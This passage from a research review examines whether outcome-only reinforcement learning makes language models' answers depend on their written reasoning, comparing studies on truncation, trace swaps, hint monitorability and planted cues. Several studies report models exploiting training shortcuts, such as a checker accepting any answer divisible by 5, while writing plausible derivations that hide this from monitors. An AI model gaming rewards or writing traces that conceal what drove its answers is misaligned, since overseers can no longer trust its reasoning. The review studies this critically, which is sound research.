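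Training on the same task can raise CIR and SR in one model and lower them in another. On advanced geometry, both fell in another model (apparently the smallest). When asked for the orthocenter of a triangle, the point where its altitudes meet, this model at first explained what an altitude is. By the end of training, it wrote only that one should use the formula for the orthocenter.

Results were much better on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. The 45-point accuracy gain is just short of the 50-point threshold, which is therefore better read as a rough description of the puzzle results than as a rule. Part of the improvement may come from learning the format, since these chat models had not previously been trained to put their reasoning and answer in separate tags.

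Yu and colleagues' example of a better trace also shows that an answer can depend on unsound reasoning. The problem asks for the area where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. Before training, the model described the two inequalities but calculated nothing. After training, it wrote a long derivation about a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. The problem contains no such triangle, but a triangle with those dimensions also has an area of 4.5.

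The puzzle results do not seem to be specific to GRPO. When Yu and colleagues trained on five of the tasks with a variant called DrGRPO, the traces were just as uninformative, and in some cases they were word for word the same.

### A base model and a chat model under the same training

*Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that RLVR improves the causal link between reasoning and answers. The researchers replace the model's trace with a random one, rather than cutting it short, and measure the loss of accuracy as a share of the largest possible loss. In a second test, they keep the trace and add a misleading remark to the question, such as "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong. In the ideal result, the "causal chain", the random trace significantly changes accuracy and the remark does not.

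After GRPO training on mathematics problems, the chat version of Qwen2.5-3B had the ideal result on four of six question sets, up from one before training. The table gives the sizes of the two effects.

| Questions | Effect of a random trace, before → after | Effect of a misleading remark, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3% → 93.8% | 7.2% → 20.4% |
| Multiplication | 72.3% → 72.4% | 6.3% → 9.0% |
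| MATH-500 | 90.2% → 72.9% | 13.1% → 0% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 49.9% → 39.2% | 11.2% → 1.5% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 58.1% → 46.0% | 3.8% → 0% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 27.3% → 27.7% | 3.1% → 1.9% |
| Average | 61.2% → 58.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |

The improvement came entirely from misleading remarks, which swayed the model less on four of the six sets after training. That is useful in itself, but the average effect of the trace fell slightly, and on MATH-500, the set closest to the training problems, it fell by 17 points. The count of ideal results also depends on a significance test, so a small change can move a set into a different category. LogiQA moved into the ideal group because the effect of the remark fell from 3.1% to 1.9%.

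The researchers also trained the base version of the same model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. Their figures, averaged over the six question sets at each checkpoint, follow a different pattern for each starting model.

| Starting model | Effect of a random trace at the start | Early checkpoint | After 1,000 steps | After 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41% | 68% (step 600) | 63% | 65% |
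| Chat model | 61% | 53% (step 200) | 63% | 59% |

The base model's dependence on the trace rose by more than half, all within the first 600 steps. Most of the rise came from arithmetic. On addition, a random trace caused only 5% of the possible loss at first, compared with 98% at the end. The chat model began at about the level the base model eventually reached and showed no clear trend. This is a good reason to expect different results from studies that start at different stages, although the evidence is only one run of each kind.

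The researchers also added irrelevant numbers to the MATH-500 problems. The chat model lost 39% of its accuracy on the altered problems before GRPO and about 17% after 2,000 steps. They report a correlation of −0.68 between changes in this loss and changes in the number of ideal results. With only four checkpoints per run, including the start, the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both measures also depend on whether the model ignores distractions in the question, so they could change together even if its use of the trace stayed the same.

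### Traces that reveal more

A trace can become more informative about what influenced an answer without the answer depending more on the trace. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studied how well a monitor, another language model, could tell from a trace that a planted hint had influenced the answer. A typical hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a certain wrong option. Other hints appeared to leak the grading code or offered an answer obtained by unauthorized access.

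Their score combines two abilities:

score = detection rate × √(a × b)

The detection rate is the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor catches. Of the other two terms, a is the share of responses without a hint that the monitor correctly does not flag, and b is the same share for responses where the model is given a hint but does not follow it. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 50% of the time with the hint and 10% without it. The hint then accounts for about 80% of the hinted answers given with the hint. If the monitor flags 60% of all hinted answers given with the hint, the detection rate is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. With a and b both at 0.9, the score is about 0.68.

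Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO for 800 steps. Both models had already learned to write long reasoning. The researchers rewarded correctness and format, and used training data from mathematics, code, science, instruction following or a mixture of these.

Most of the improvement came early. With mathematics data, the score rose by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then fell by 0.04. With the full mixture, it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. Training on science alone added only 0.06 early and nothing later, and it made Qwen's traces less revealing on code questions. The early gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Xiong and colleagues compared the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps with a single starting value, and random variation between checkpoints would tend to produce a gain that way.

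Higher accuracy did not explain the gains, since its correlation with the score was weak and changed sign across models and subjects. Higher scores did go along with a narrower range of outputs. For the DeepSeek model on medical questions, the correlation between the score and the entropy of its responses was −0.82, so checkpoints with more predictable text tended to reveal hints better. Attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier text when it produces a token, also shifted. In checkpoints with higher scores, both the trace and the answer attended more to the question, while the answer often attended less to the trace.

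Xiong and colleagues conclude that the gains came from these changes rather than from stronger reliance on the trace. The attention result is indirect evidence. The attention weights for each token add up to 1, so more attention to the question tends to leave less for the trace. A model can also take a decisive number from a trace that gets little attention overall.

They also ran a draft-to-answer test, in which they changed the conclusion at the end of reasoning drafts, many of them written by a larger Qwen model, and had the trained models answer from the edited drafts. They measured whether the answer matched the changed conclusion, and whether a model gave the same answer when it had to respond at once as when it could first explain further.

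For Qwen3-4B, these measures rose and fell with the hint score on most tasks. For the DeepSeek model, they did so on competition mathematics but less consistently elsewhere. This is in tension with the conclusion about reliance because, at least in Qwen, the more revealing checkpoints also gave answers that followed a draft more closely. One weakness of the test is that a model can pass by copying the last line and ignoring everything before it.

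The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When Xiong and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model on mathematics problems it usually solved, its average score reached 0.39, compared with 0.21 when they trained it on problems it usually failed. They suggest that right answers were too rare on the hard problems to sharpen the model's habits. On easier test questions, traces also revealed more about outside influences. Jia and Mu, by contrast, found that models followed corrupted steps more often on harder questions, so a model may rely more on its trace when the trace reveals less about those influences.

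### Comparisons between different models

Much of the evidence that reinforcement learning makes answers depend more on the reasoning comes from comparing finished models. *Correlation or Causation* tested three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. The ordinary chat model and a distilled model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses, each had the ideal result on three of six sets of questions. QwQ-32B, which the researchers describe as trained almost entirely by RLVR, had it on five.

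Here too, the RLVR models' advantage has little to do with how they use their reasoning. Replacing the written reasoning significantly changed accuracy in 17 of 18 cases across three distilled models, and in 11 of 12 for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The distilled models missed the ideal result mainly because misleading remarks still swayed them. So the study supports the claim that RLVR makes models harder to distract, but by its figures the distilled models used their reasoning about as often as the RLVR models did.

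DeepSeek-R1 writes a long deliberation and then a shorter worked solution before its final answer, and the researchers replaced each part separately. Replacing the deliberation with a random one caused at most 1.9% of the possible loss and never made a significant difference. Replacing the solution with a random one caused between 8% and 72%. Almost all of the measurable effect therefore came from the text closest to the answer. The deliberation may still have helped, because the solution may already have contained everything useful from it.

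Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning on reasoning is the best predictor of whether individual steps matter. They tested 16 models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. They also gave the model each sentence alone to see whether it was enough to recover the original answer.

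| Model | Film reviews: answer changes when one sentence is removed | Film reviews: one sentence is enough | Mathematics: answer changes when one sentence is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 68.0% | 88.7% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% |
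| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% |

The grouping behind this conclusion is unreliable. Basu and Chakraborty count three models as trained by reinforcement learning, o4-mini and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, but their methods section identifies the DeepSeek models as distilled versions, which learned by imitation. They put Grok-4's reasoning mode in the other group, although its developer has not disclosed how it was trained. They say they based this on its behaviour, which assumes the conclusion, because a model whose steps are unimportant is then classified as not trained by reinforcement learning. Nemotron-Ultra, also outside their reinforcement-learning group, matched o4-mini on mathematics.

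The figures for the remaining model, o4-mini, are hard to accept. Each film review is either positive or negative, and the prompt with a single sentence of reasoning also included the review. A model that guessed at random would match its original answer about half the time, yet o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program could not recognise an answer in many of its replies and counted these as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty had already found one such fault. A program that misread answers about news topics had given Claude Opus a score of 73% on the test that removed sentences, and the corrected score was 3.5%.

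Even with perfect scoring, their test would differ from what happens in training, because they pasted the sentences left after truncation into a new prompt and asked for an answer. Each model was therefore reading supplied reasoning rather than continuing its own.

Basu and Chakraborty also cite a contrary result. They report that in *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), RLVR lowered the faithfulness of reasoning by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

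### Early commitment when training contains a shortcut

Truncation can also show how a model behaves after it has learned a known shortcut. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built shortcuts into GRPO training for mathematics and code. In one version, the number labelling each mathematics question was also its correct answer. In another, the checker accepted any answer divisible by 5, as well as the right one. A third setup used no special training, but the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured the correct answer.

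They stopped each trace after every step, forced an answer, and measured how certain the model was. They then compared shortcut responses with faithful ones. In the versions with hints, a response was a shortcut if the model was right only with the hint, and faithful if the model didn't need the hint to be right. With the biased checker, a shortcut was an answer that only that checker would accept.

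Confidence tended to start high in shortcut responses and build gradually in faithful ones. With the labelled questions, a randomly chosen shortcut response in mathematics had a higher overall confidence score than a randomly chosen faithful one about 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 78% for the professor's hint, and lower for code. Difficulty cannot easily explain the difference, because the faithful responses were to questions the model could solve unaided, and one would expect it to be confident sooner on those.

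Zhang and colleagues also found that shortcuts became easier to detect in later checkpoints, as the model relied on them more. Reading the traces worked much less well. GPT-4o often failed to distinguish shortcut responses from others because they still contained plausible derivations.

One response shows that a model can still write out its reasoning while using a shortcut to answer. The model had to find the constant term in (1 + x²)(1 − 1/x)⁶. It correctly identified the two contributions as 1 and 15, wrote that it was adding them, and answered 15. The correct answer is 16, but 15 earned the reward because it is divisible by 5.

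This is strong evidence that an outcome-only reward can lead a model to commit to answers early if the training data or checker contains a shortcut. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues trained a model without a planted shortcut, but they used it to compare rewards and accuracy and did not report whether it became confident earlier in its reasoning after training than before.

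### Why the results differ

The designs differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Study | What it compares | Starting models | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Same model before and after | Chat models, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Cut the trace short | Separate models trained to answer directly |
| *Correlation or Causation* | Same model before and after, and different models | Base, chat and distilled models | Replace the trace | Misleading remark with the trace unchanged |
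| Xiong and colleagues | Same model before and after | Models already trained to reason at length | Hint in the question, or changed conclusion in a draft | Same training with different data |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Different models | Finished models, some with undisclosed training | Remove one sentence | Accuracy when asked for a direct answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different responses from the same model | Small chat models | Force an answer after each step | Remove the hint or correct the checker |

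Only the first three papers follow a model through training, and they disagree less than their titles suggest. None shows a general rise in dependence on the reasoning in a model that could already follow instructions. The clearest rises were in a base model and on hard mathematics, where starting scores left room for improvement and problems usually take several steps.

The breadth of the training data may matter as much as the starting model. Yu and colleagues trained each copy on a single puzzle, which gave it ample opportunity to learn to produce that kind of answer directly. Their mathematics problems were more varied, and dependence on the reasoning rose after training on them. Xiong and colleagues also found that gains lasted longest with the broadest mixture of data. Training one model on all 40 puzzles would test this explanation, since the puzzles and the measure would stay the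 same.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the measures. If training adds more checking after the answer is settled, CIR falls, but replacing the whole trace could have the same large effect as before. On the puzzles, CIR more likely fell because some traces shrank to almost nothing. Extra checking probably does not explain those falls, because longer traces there tended to have higher CIR.

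Confidence can push CIR the other way. Suppose the model's final answer has a probability of 0.1 when the trace is cut early and 0.3 after the full trace, a divergence of about 0.05. If training raises the second probability to 0.95 and leaves the first unchanged, the divergence rises to 0.62. The trace now affects the answer more, but possibly because the model has learned to copy its own conclusion more reliably, with no change in how it reasons. Outcome-only training usually makes models more certain, so a rise in CIR is easier to interpret alongside the probabilities at each cut.

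## What happens when the reasoning is replaced or its content removed

Giving a model the wrong reasoning trace shows whether it follows the trace when other evidence disagrees. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Yixuan Li and colleagues tested models that rate image quality by showing them one image with the trace they had written about another. Before outcome-only training, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the image described in the trace. After training, it mostly rated the image it was shown. Its own traces had also become more informative, so a model's traces can become more useful even as the model relies on them less.

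### How the models learned to rate images

Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote a trace and then a score from 1 to 5, and GRPO rewarded only the score and the format. A "score" reward gave credit when the score was close enough to the average human rating. A "rank" reward depended on how well the model's preference between two images matched the human ratings.

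The rank reward comes from *VisualQuality-R1* (2025), which reports that the model's reasoning traces improved along with its scores. Early in training, the trace for a computer-enlarged image missed the flaws and the score was too high. Later, the trace included the blur and the score was more accurate. The better reasoning may not have caused the better score, because the model may have become better at detecting flaws, which would improve both.

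Li and colleagues collected 512 complete sets of scores from each model and measured accuracy by rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even the untrained model's best set was less accurate than a typical set from the trained model, so the improvement was more than lucky sampling. Averaging the untrained model's scores for each image closed much of the gap on unfamiliar kinds of images, but not on the kind used in training. Training therefore improved the model's judgement as well as reducing random error.

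### Another image's trace

The table shows results on KADID-10k, a collection of artificially distorted images, for models trained on images from the same collection. The last two columns compare the models' scores after a swapped trace with human ratings of the image shown and of the image the trace described.

| Model | Rank correlation with its own trace | After a swap, with the image shown | After a swap, with the trace's image |
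|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7B, score reward | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 7B, rank reward | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 32B, untrained | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| 32B, score reward | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

The untrained models rated the wrong image about as accurately as they normally rated the right one, making almost no use of the right image even though they were shown it. Both trained 7B models relied on the image rather than the trace. The trained 32B model still relied on the trace more than the image, but less heavily than before training.

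In the 7B model trained with the score reward, the swapped trace still moved the score towards the other image's quality in 85% of cases, compared with 71% before training. Since the scores stayed close to the right image's ratings, most of these shifts must have been small. Training seems to have made the shifts smaller but not less frequent.

The effect of size is uncertain because Li and colleagues trained only one 32B model. They also found that its traces had moved further from the text the untrained model would normally write. They suggest that a larger shift may go with heavier reliance on the trace, but one model is too few to test that idea.

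### Missing text and false text

Replacing the whole trace with filler tokens of the same length hardly affected accuracy, even in the untrained models. Most rank correlations changed by less than 0.02, and the untrained 7B model's correlation on KADID-10k rose from 0.60 to 0.65.

Like Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the untrained image models could do without their traces but were misled by false ones. For example, if filler replaces the trace for a badly blurred photograph, the model can still see the blur and answer 2. If the trace instead describes a sharp, colourful photograph, the text contradicts the image, and the untrained model follows the text.

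The model could therefore already score directly from the image before training. If anything, the untrained 7B model's own reasoning made its scores slightly worse, so relying more on the image would have earned more reward. This may be why the trained model relied more on the image, although Li and colleagues did not test the cause.

They also shuffled the words of each trace, which changed accuracy by less than 0.02. They treat this as another way of removing the content, but a shuffled trace still contains words such as "blurry" and "noisy". *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can still use a shuffled trace. Three large reasoning models were given their own traces for problems from the 2025 AIME and made to answer immediately. They were right between 62% and 90% of the time with the words shuffled, but at most 4% of the time with no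 trace. The filler test is therefore much better evidence than the shuffling test that the image models didn't need the content.

Chen and colleagues also found that false text does not always mislead a model. They inserted "Thus answer: 123." into one model's traces up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Accuracy stayed at about 91%, presumably because the rest of the trace, unlike a trace about a different image, still supported the true answer.

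### Useful traces and used traces

Li and colleagues then swapped traces between the trained and untrained models, always for the same image, to separate the effect of better traces from that of a better scorer. The table gives rank correlations on KADID-10k for models trained with the score reward.

| Who wrote the trace | Who gave the score | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 0.60 | 0.58 |
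| Trained | Untrained | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Untrained | Trained | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Trained | Trained | 0.89 | 0.82 |

At 7B, the trained model's traces raised the untrained model's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.88. The trained model's accuracy barely changed, from 0.88 with the untrained model's traces to 0.89 with its own. At 32B, the trained model's traces raised both models' accuracy, by 0.22 and 0.16.

A trace is useful if it contains information that would help some reader answer correctly, and it is used if it affects the answer of the model that wrote it. The trained 7B model's traces were highly useful but, by this measure, little used. Better perception could have improved both the descriptions and the scores without the descriptions causing the higher scores.

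Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as Representation*, argue that such models generalize well because they turn images into compact text descriptions. They also built a system that matches images directly to the descriptions a trained model had learned to produce. The system generalizes about as well as the reasoning models without writing a trace, and it uses less than 5% of their parameters and running time. The descriptions helped build the system, but it does not need to write them to score an image. Similarly, writing traces may have helped Li's models learn, because the swap test covers only how the finished models used their traces.

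Outcome-only training does not always make traces more useful. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, trained two small models with GRPO on medical calculations. They removed the stated answers from the models' traces and gave the traces to five other models. The five models' average accuracy rose from 25% with Llama-3.2-3B's traces from before training to 44% with those from after. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model left their average accuracy with its traces at about 30%, although they agreed with one another much more often.

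A model can also use a trace that is less useful to other models. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained small models to solve GSM8K problems either with a variant of GRPO or by imitating worked solutions. Other models predicted the final answer less well from parts of the GRPO-trained Llama model's traces than from parts of the imitation-trained one's. Yet replacing the GRPO-trained model's trace with one for another question lowered the probability of its original answer by roughly 0.6 to 0.7, so the model was clearly using its trace.

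### Steering the model's internal activity

Li and colleagues also tried to change the score without changing the text. They trained a probe to estimate image quality from the model's internal activity at the last token of the trace. Training had made these estimates more accurate. They then shifted the activity so that the probe's estimate rose or fell by up to one point on the five-point scale. Rank correlation changed by at most 0.005, no more than it did after a shift in an unrelated direction.

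They take this as further evidence that a trace can be informative without determining the score, but it is weaker evidence than the swap. If the shift had raised every image's score by one point, the order of the images and the rank correlation would not have changed. The untrained models also barely responded to steering, although the swap had shown that they relied almost entirely on the text. The most likely reason is that the models can still use all the other tokens in the trace to produce the score, and the shift did not change those tokens.

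### Planted cues

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the score reward could teach a model to rely on something unrelated to image quality. They added a short cue to each prompt, such as an unverified preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50. For about 90% of the training images, they gave better images the higher rating and worse images the lower one. They also trained control models on the same images with randomly assigned cues.

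The table gives the rank correlations of the models whose cues had predicted quality in training.

| Cue | Cue matches quality | Cue reversed | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50 | 0.88 | −0.01 | 0.76 |
| Good or bad image source | 0.88 | −0.03 | 0.78 |
| Neutral sentence, written eight times or once | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Letter A or B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The control models stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 in every condition. A model trained with a predictive cue could therefore look better than its control on a test with the same cue without being any better at judging images. Even the number of times a neutral sentence appeared became a strong influence.

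The same reward could also teach a model to ignore a cue. Before training, changing the preliminary rating from 1.50 to 4.50 raised the model's score for the same image by 0.82 points. Training with predictive ratings increased this effect to 1.37 points, while training with random ones reduced it to less than 0.01, so the model learned to rely on the ratings when they predicted the reward. Li and colleagues did not test whether the ratings affected the scores directly or through the reasoning traces. The experiment is therefore evidence about shortcuts but doesn't show whether the reasoning was detached from the answers.

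### From perception to reasoning

Rating an image is unusually easy to do without written reasoning, unlike problems that require a long series of steps. *Perception-R1* (2025) found that explicit thinking lowered performance on all four visual tasks it tested.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to combine a long sequence of symbols according to fixed rules, where each result depends on the one before. The models learned first from written steps and then from a reward for the final answer alone. They reached 71% to 80% accuracy with their reasoning traces. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the trace, accuracy fell to between 1.4% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among the 60 possible answers.

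Models also depend heavily on the trace for ordinary mathematics. He and colleagues replaced the traces of four open reasoning models with filler and made them answer immediately. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME. They saw the same pattern in models trained by GRPO, even when the reward was random, so the need for a trace here seems to come from the task rather than the reward.

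In Sullivan and Koller's swap test on Qwen2.5-1.5B after outcome-only training, replacing the model's trace with one from another question lowered the probability of the original answer by about 0.84 to 0.92. The drop was about as large, at 0.85 to 0.87, for versions trained to imitate worked solutions. There are no figures for the original model, so the test does not show whether either kind of training made the model rely more on its trace.

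Even visual models do not always come to favour the image. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) reversed the swap by changing the image and keeping the reasoning about the old one. Performance fell as the models received more of the old reasoning, most sharply in models built to think before answering. Li's results show that outcome-only training can shift a model towards a direct path that already works well. They are much weaker evidence about tasks where the direct path is weak, and even on image quality the shift was far from complete at 32B.

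### Irrelevant traces in maze planning

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues replaced traces in the training data instead of at test time. Their models had to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The example traces recorded the steps of A*, a search algorithm that first explores the squares that seem to lie on the shortest route. A program could therefore check whether every step was valid.

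One study trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to imitate 500,000 examples. Some models saw the correct trace for each maze, while others saw the same mazes and solutions with traces taken from different mazes. On new mazes without loops, models trained on correct traces solved 80%, those trained on irrelevant traces solved 83%, and a model trained on solutions alone solved 10%. On cave-like maps with loops, models trained on irrelevant traces solved 89%, compared with 56% for those trained on correct traces.

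The irrelevant traces cannot have helped the models by giving them information about the maze. *Position* (2025), a related paper from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the traces mean. The extra tokens may also have given the models more computation before they answered.

The result looks less striking in a pretrained model. When Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, it solved at least 98% of the loop-free mazes whether it learned from correct traces, irrelevant traces or solutions alone. On mazes with long corridors, which were unlike its training examples, its accuracy was 99% with correct traces, 77% with irrelevant traces and 78% with solutions alone.

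All of these models learned by imitation, which, unlike an outcome-only reward, directly taught some of them to write irrelevant traces. Valmeekam and colleagues tested outcome rewards separately by continuing to train the small models with GRPO.

| Mazes and example traces | Correct paths before → after GRPO | Valid traces among correct paths, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
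| Loop-free, irrelevant traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Cave-like, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Cave-like, irrelevant traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

GRPO improved the solutions every time but never repaired the irrelevant traces. It cannot reinforce valid traces if the model never writes any. On the cave-like maps, the model that had learned from correct traces solved more problems after GRPO, but it made more mistakes in its search, so fewer of its traces were valid. This drop in validity comes from a single GRPO run, and validity also varied between imitation runs. A second model trained on the same maps started with 59% valid traces instead of 81%.

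Models that had learned from a mixture of correct and irrelevant traces also changed in different directions. On loop-free mazes, the share of correct paths with valid traces rose from 85% to 92% when a quarter of the example traces were irrelevant. It fell from 81% to 74% when half were irrelevant, and from 30% to 13% when three-quarters were. Geodesic's model, in which the more common of two equally rewarded habits spreads, could explain the first and last results. It doesn't explain the middle one, where valid traces lost ground despite being more common at the start. Irrelevant traces may have led to correct paths more often than valid ones did when half the examples were irrelevant.

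The checking program tests whether a trace follows the rules of A*, but a model could still rely on a trace that breaks them. In the model that had learned from correct traces on cave-like maps, contradictions between traces and answers became rarer during GRPO. Among its traces that followed the rules all the way to the goal, across all five kinds of test maze, the share whose path differed from the final answer fell from about 14% to 10%. Testing whether the answers depended on the traces would require swapping traces between mazes at test time, as Li and colleagues did with images.

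## Is the reward at fault, or the starting model? Attempts to restore the link

Researchers have tried to reconnect reasoning and answers by changing the model before reinforcement learning or changing the reward during it. The results are also evidence about what causes the detachment. If training on a few example traces beforehand fixes the problem while the reward stays the same, the outcome-only reward can't be the whole cause. The starting model can't be the whole cause either if a new reward fixes the problem in that same model.

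Some of the new rewards give a model a bonus for using its trace, some for agreement between trace and answer, and some for reasoning that looks sound to a judge. One way to tell them apart is to work out how much of the bonus a model would collect if it got every answer right while ignoring its trace.

### Showing the model how to reason

Yu and colleagues picked eight puzzle tasks on which ordinary RLVR had left Qwen2.5-3B with CIR and SR close to zero. They suspected that the model couldn't write useful reasoning for these tasks, so the reward had none to reinforce.

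To test this, they had a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, explain solutions as if to a student. They used SFT to train the small model on 2 to 512 of these explanations, but not on the final answers. They then ran RLVR with the usual outcome-only reward.

| Example traces | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
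| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy rose too, from about 0.3 without examples to as much as 0.63. On the matrix puzzles, the model now wrote out each intermediate matrix instead of restating the task.

Both scores rose further during RLVR, although the reward had not changed. Wen and colleagues' theorem would predict this once good traces lead to right answers more often than bad ones. Even two examples made a difference. That is hardly enough to teach a model to solve sudokus, so they may only have prompted it to write out steps it could already perform.

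Yu and colleagues selected these eight tasks because their scores were near zero, so the experiment doesn't show what example traces would do for a model that already writes usable reasoning. Some of the gain may also come from style. CIR tends to be higher for longer traces, and the examples probably made the traces longer. GPT-4o-mini, which judged SR, comes from the same company as the model that wrote the examples, so it may follow that kind of explanation more easily.

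### Adding CIR or SR to the reward

Yu and colleagues also tried the opposite repair. They kept the original starting model, used no expert traces, and added one of their two scores to the reward for each response:

reward = outcome reward + α × SR

reward = outcome reward + β × CIR

To save computation, they calculated CIR by cutting the trace at every tenth of its length instead of at every token. The best weights they found were α = 1 and β = 1. With either bonus, both CIR and SR generally improved, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone.

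The CIR bonus lets GRPO learn from a group in which every answer is right. Suppose four responses all give the correct answer, 19, two with a CIR of 0.02 and two with a CIR of 0.30. With the exact-match reward alone, all four advantages are zero. With the bonus, the rewards are 1.02, 1.02, 1.30 and 1.30, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1.

A model that ignored its trace would get no CIR bonus, because cutting the trace would not change its answer. CIR therefore rewards use of the trace more directly than any of the other bonuses. But it also gives a larger bonus to traces that reach the answer late. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.1 until the trace reaches it and 0.95 afterwards. With ten cuts, a trace that reaches the answer at the end earns a bonus of about 0.56, while one that reaches it halfway through and then checks it until the end earns about 0.25. The bonus could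 teach a model to skip its checks or to delay stating a result it already has.

SR rewards a trace that another model can follow, whether or not the model that wrote it used it. A model could therefore earn the whole bonus by writing a clear derivation that it doesn't use to reach its answer. With α at 1, a clear trace with a wrong answer earns as much as a vague trace with a right one, although this did not reduce accuracy in practice. SR requires two calls to GPT-4o-mini for every response, which is why the team sampled only four responses per question.

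Each bonus raised the score it did not include. This is more informative than a rise in the rewarded score, because scores usually improve when training rewards them. SR−, the stricter version that guards against copying the question, also rose.

### What the two repairs imply about the cause

Example traces worked with the original reward, and a new reward worked with the original model. If the two experiments covered comparable tasks, low scores came from combining a model that rarely wrote useful traces with a reward that did nothing to encourage them.

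The example traces raised accuracy, while the bonuses left it roughly unchanged and did not reliably help on tasks where the model began with almost no right answers. Yu and colleagues explain that the bonuses add no information about how to solve a task. A model may therefore fail to use its trace because it can't write a good one or because it doesn't need one. Examples address the first problem. A CIR bonus can make a model rely on a trace it could have done without, which may still be worthwhile for people who want to monitor its reasoning.

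Training each task with and without examples, and with and without the bonus, would show how much each contributes and whether they add up.

### Training on disrupted reasoning

Swaroop and colleagues' method, LIFT, also trains models to use their reasoning, but through SFT instead of reinforcement learning. It builds on their test of replacing one step with an irrelevant fact. They had each model write traces for 1,000 questions, replaced one step at a time, and let the model continue. They kept a disrupted trace if the change had made the original answer between about 1.6 and 3,000 times less likely. They then trained the model to imitate only the text after the replaced step, so that it would not learn to write the irrelevant fact, and gave more weight to traces where the disruption had been greater.

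The comparison models learned only from final answers. The table shows their scores on the left of each arrow and LIFT's on the right. A higher score means that changing the trace made the original answer less likely.

| Model and questions | Replace a step, rewrite the rest | Replace a step, keep the rest | Delete the step and the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 → 1.71 | 1.10 → 1.63 | 3.95 → 5.32 | 50% → 41% |
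| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 → 1.33 | 0.43 → 0.75 | 3.47 → 4.66 | 90% → 87% |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 87% → 91% |

LIFT selects its training data using the measure in the first column of scores, so the other two measures are fairer tests. Scores on both improved. Deletion is especially useful because it involves no planted text.

Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell by nine points, more than their margins of error suggest would happen by chance. LIFT itself may have caused the drop. A model scores well on the replacement tests when an irrelevant fact leads it to a different answer, so LIFT could be partly training models to be misled by irrelevant facts.

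To protect accuracy, the team added the correct answer to the end of many disrupted traces. This teaches the model to give the right answer whatever the trace contains, which works against the method's main aim. When they gave these answers no weight, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 1.33 to 3.14, but its accuracy fell from 87% to 39%.

Preparing the data took about 24 hours for each of the larger models, while fine-tuning took about ten minutes. The experiment does not show whether the gains would survive a later round of outcome-only reinforcement learning.

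### Answers that survive a second attempt

Huang and colleagues turned their option-shuffling test into a training reward called ACRE. The bonus depends on the model's answers before and after the shuffle:

- α₁ if they agree and are right
- α₂ if they differ and one of them is right
- α₃ if they agree and are wrong
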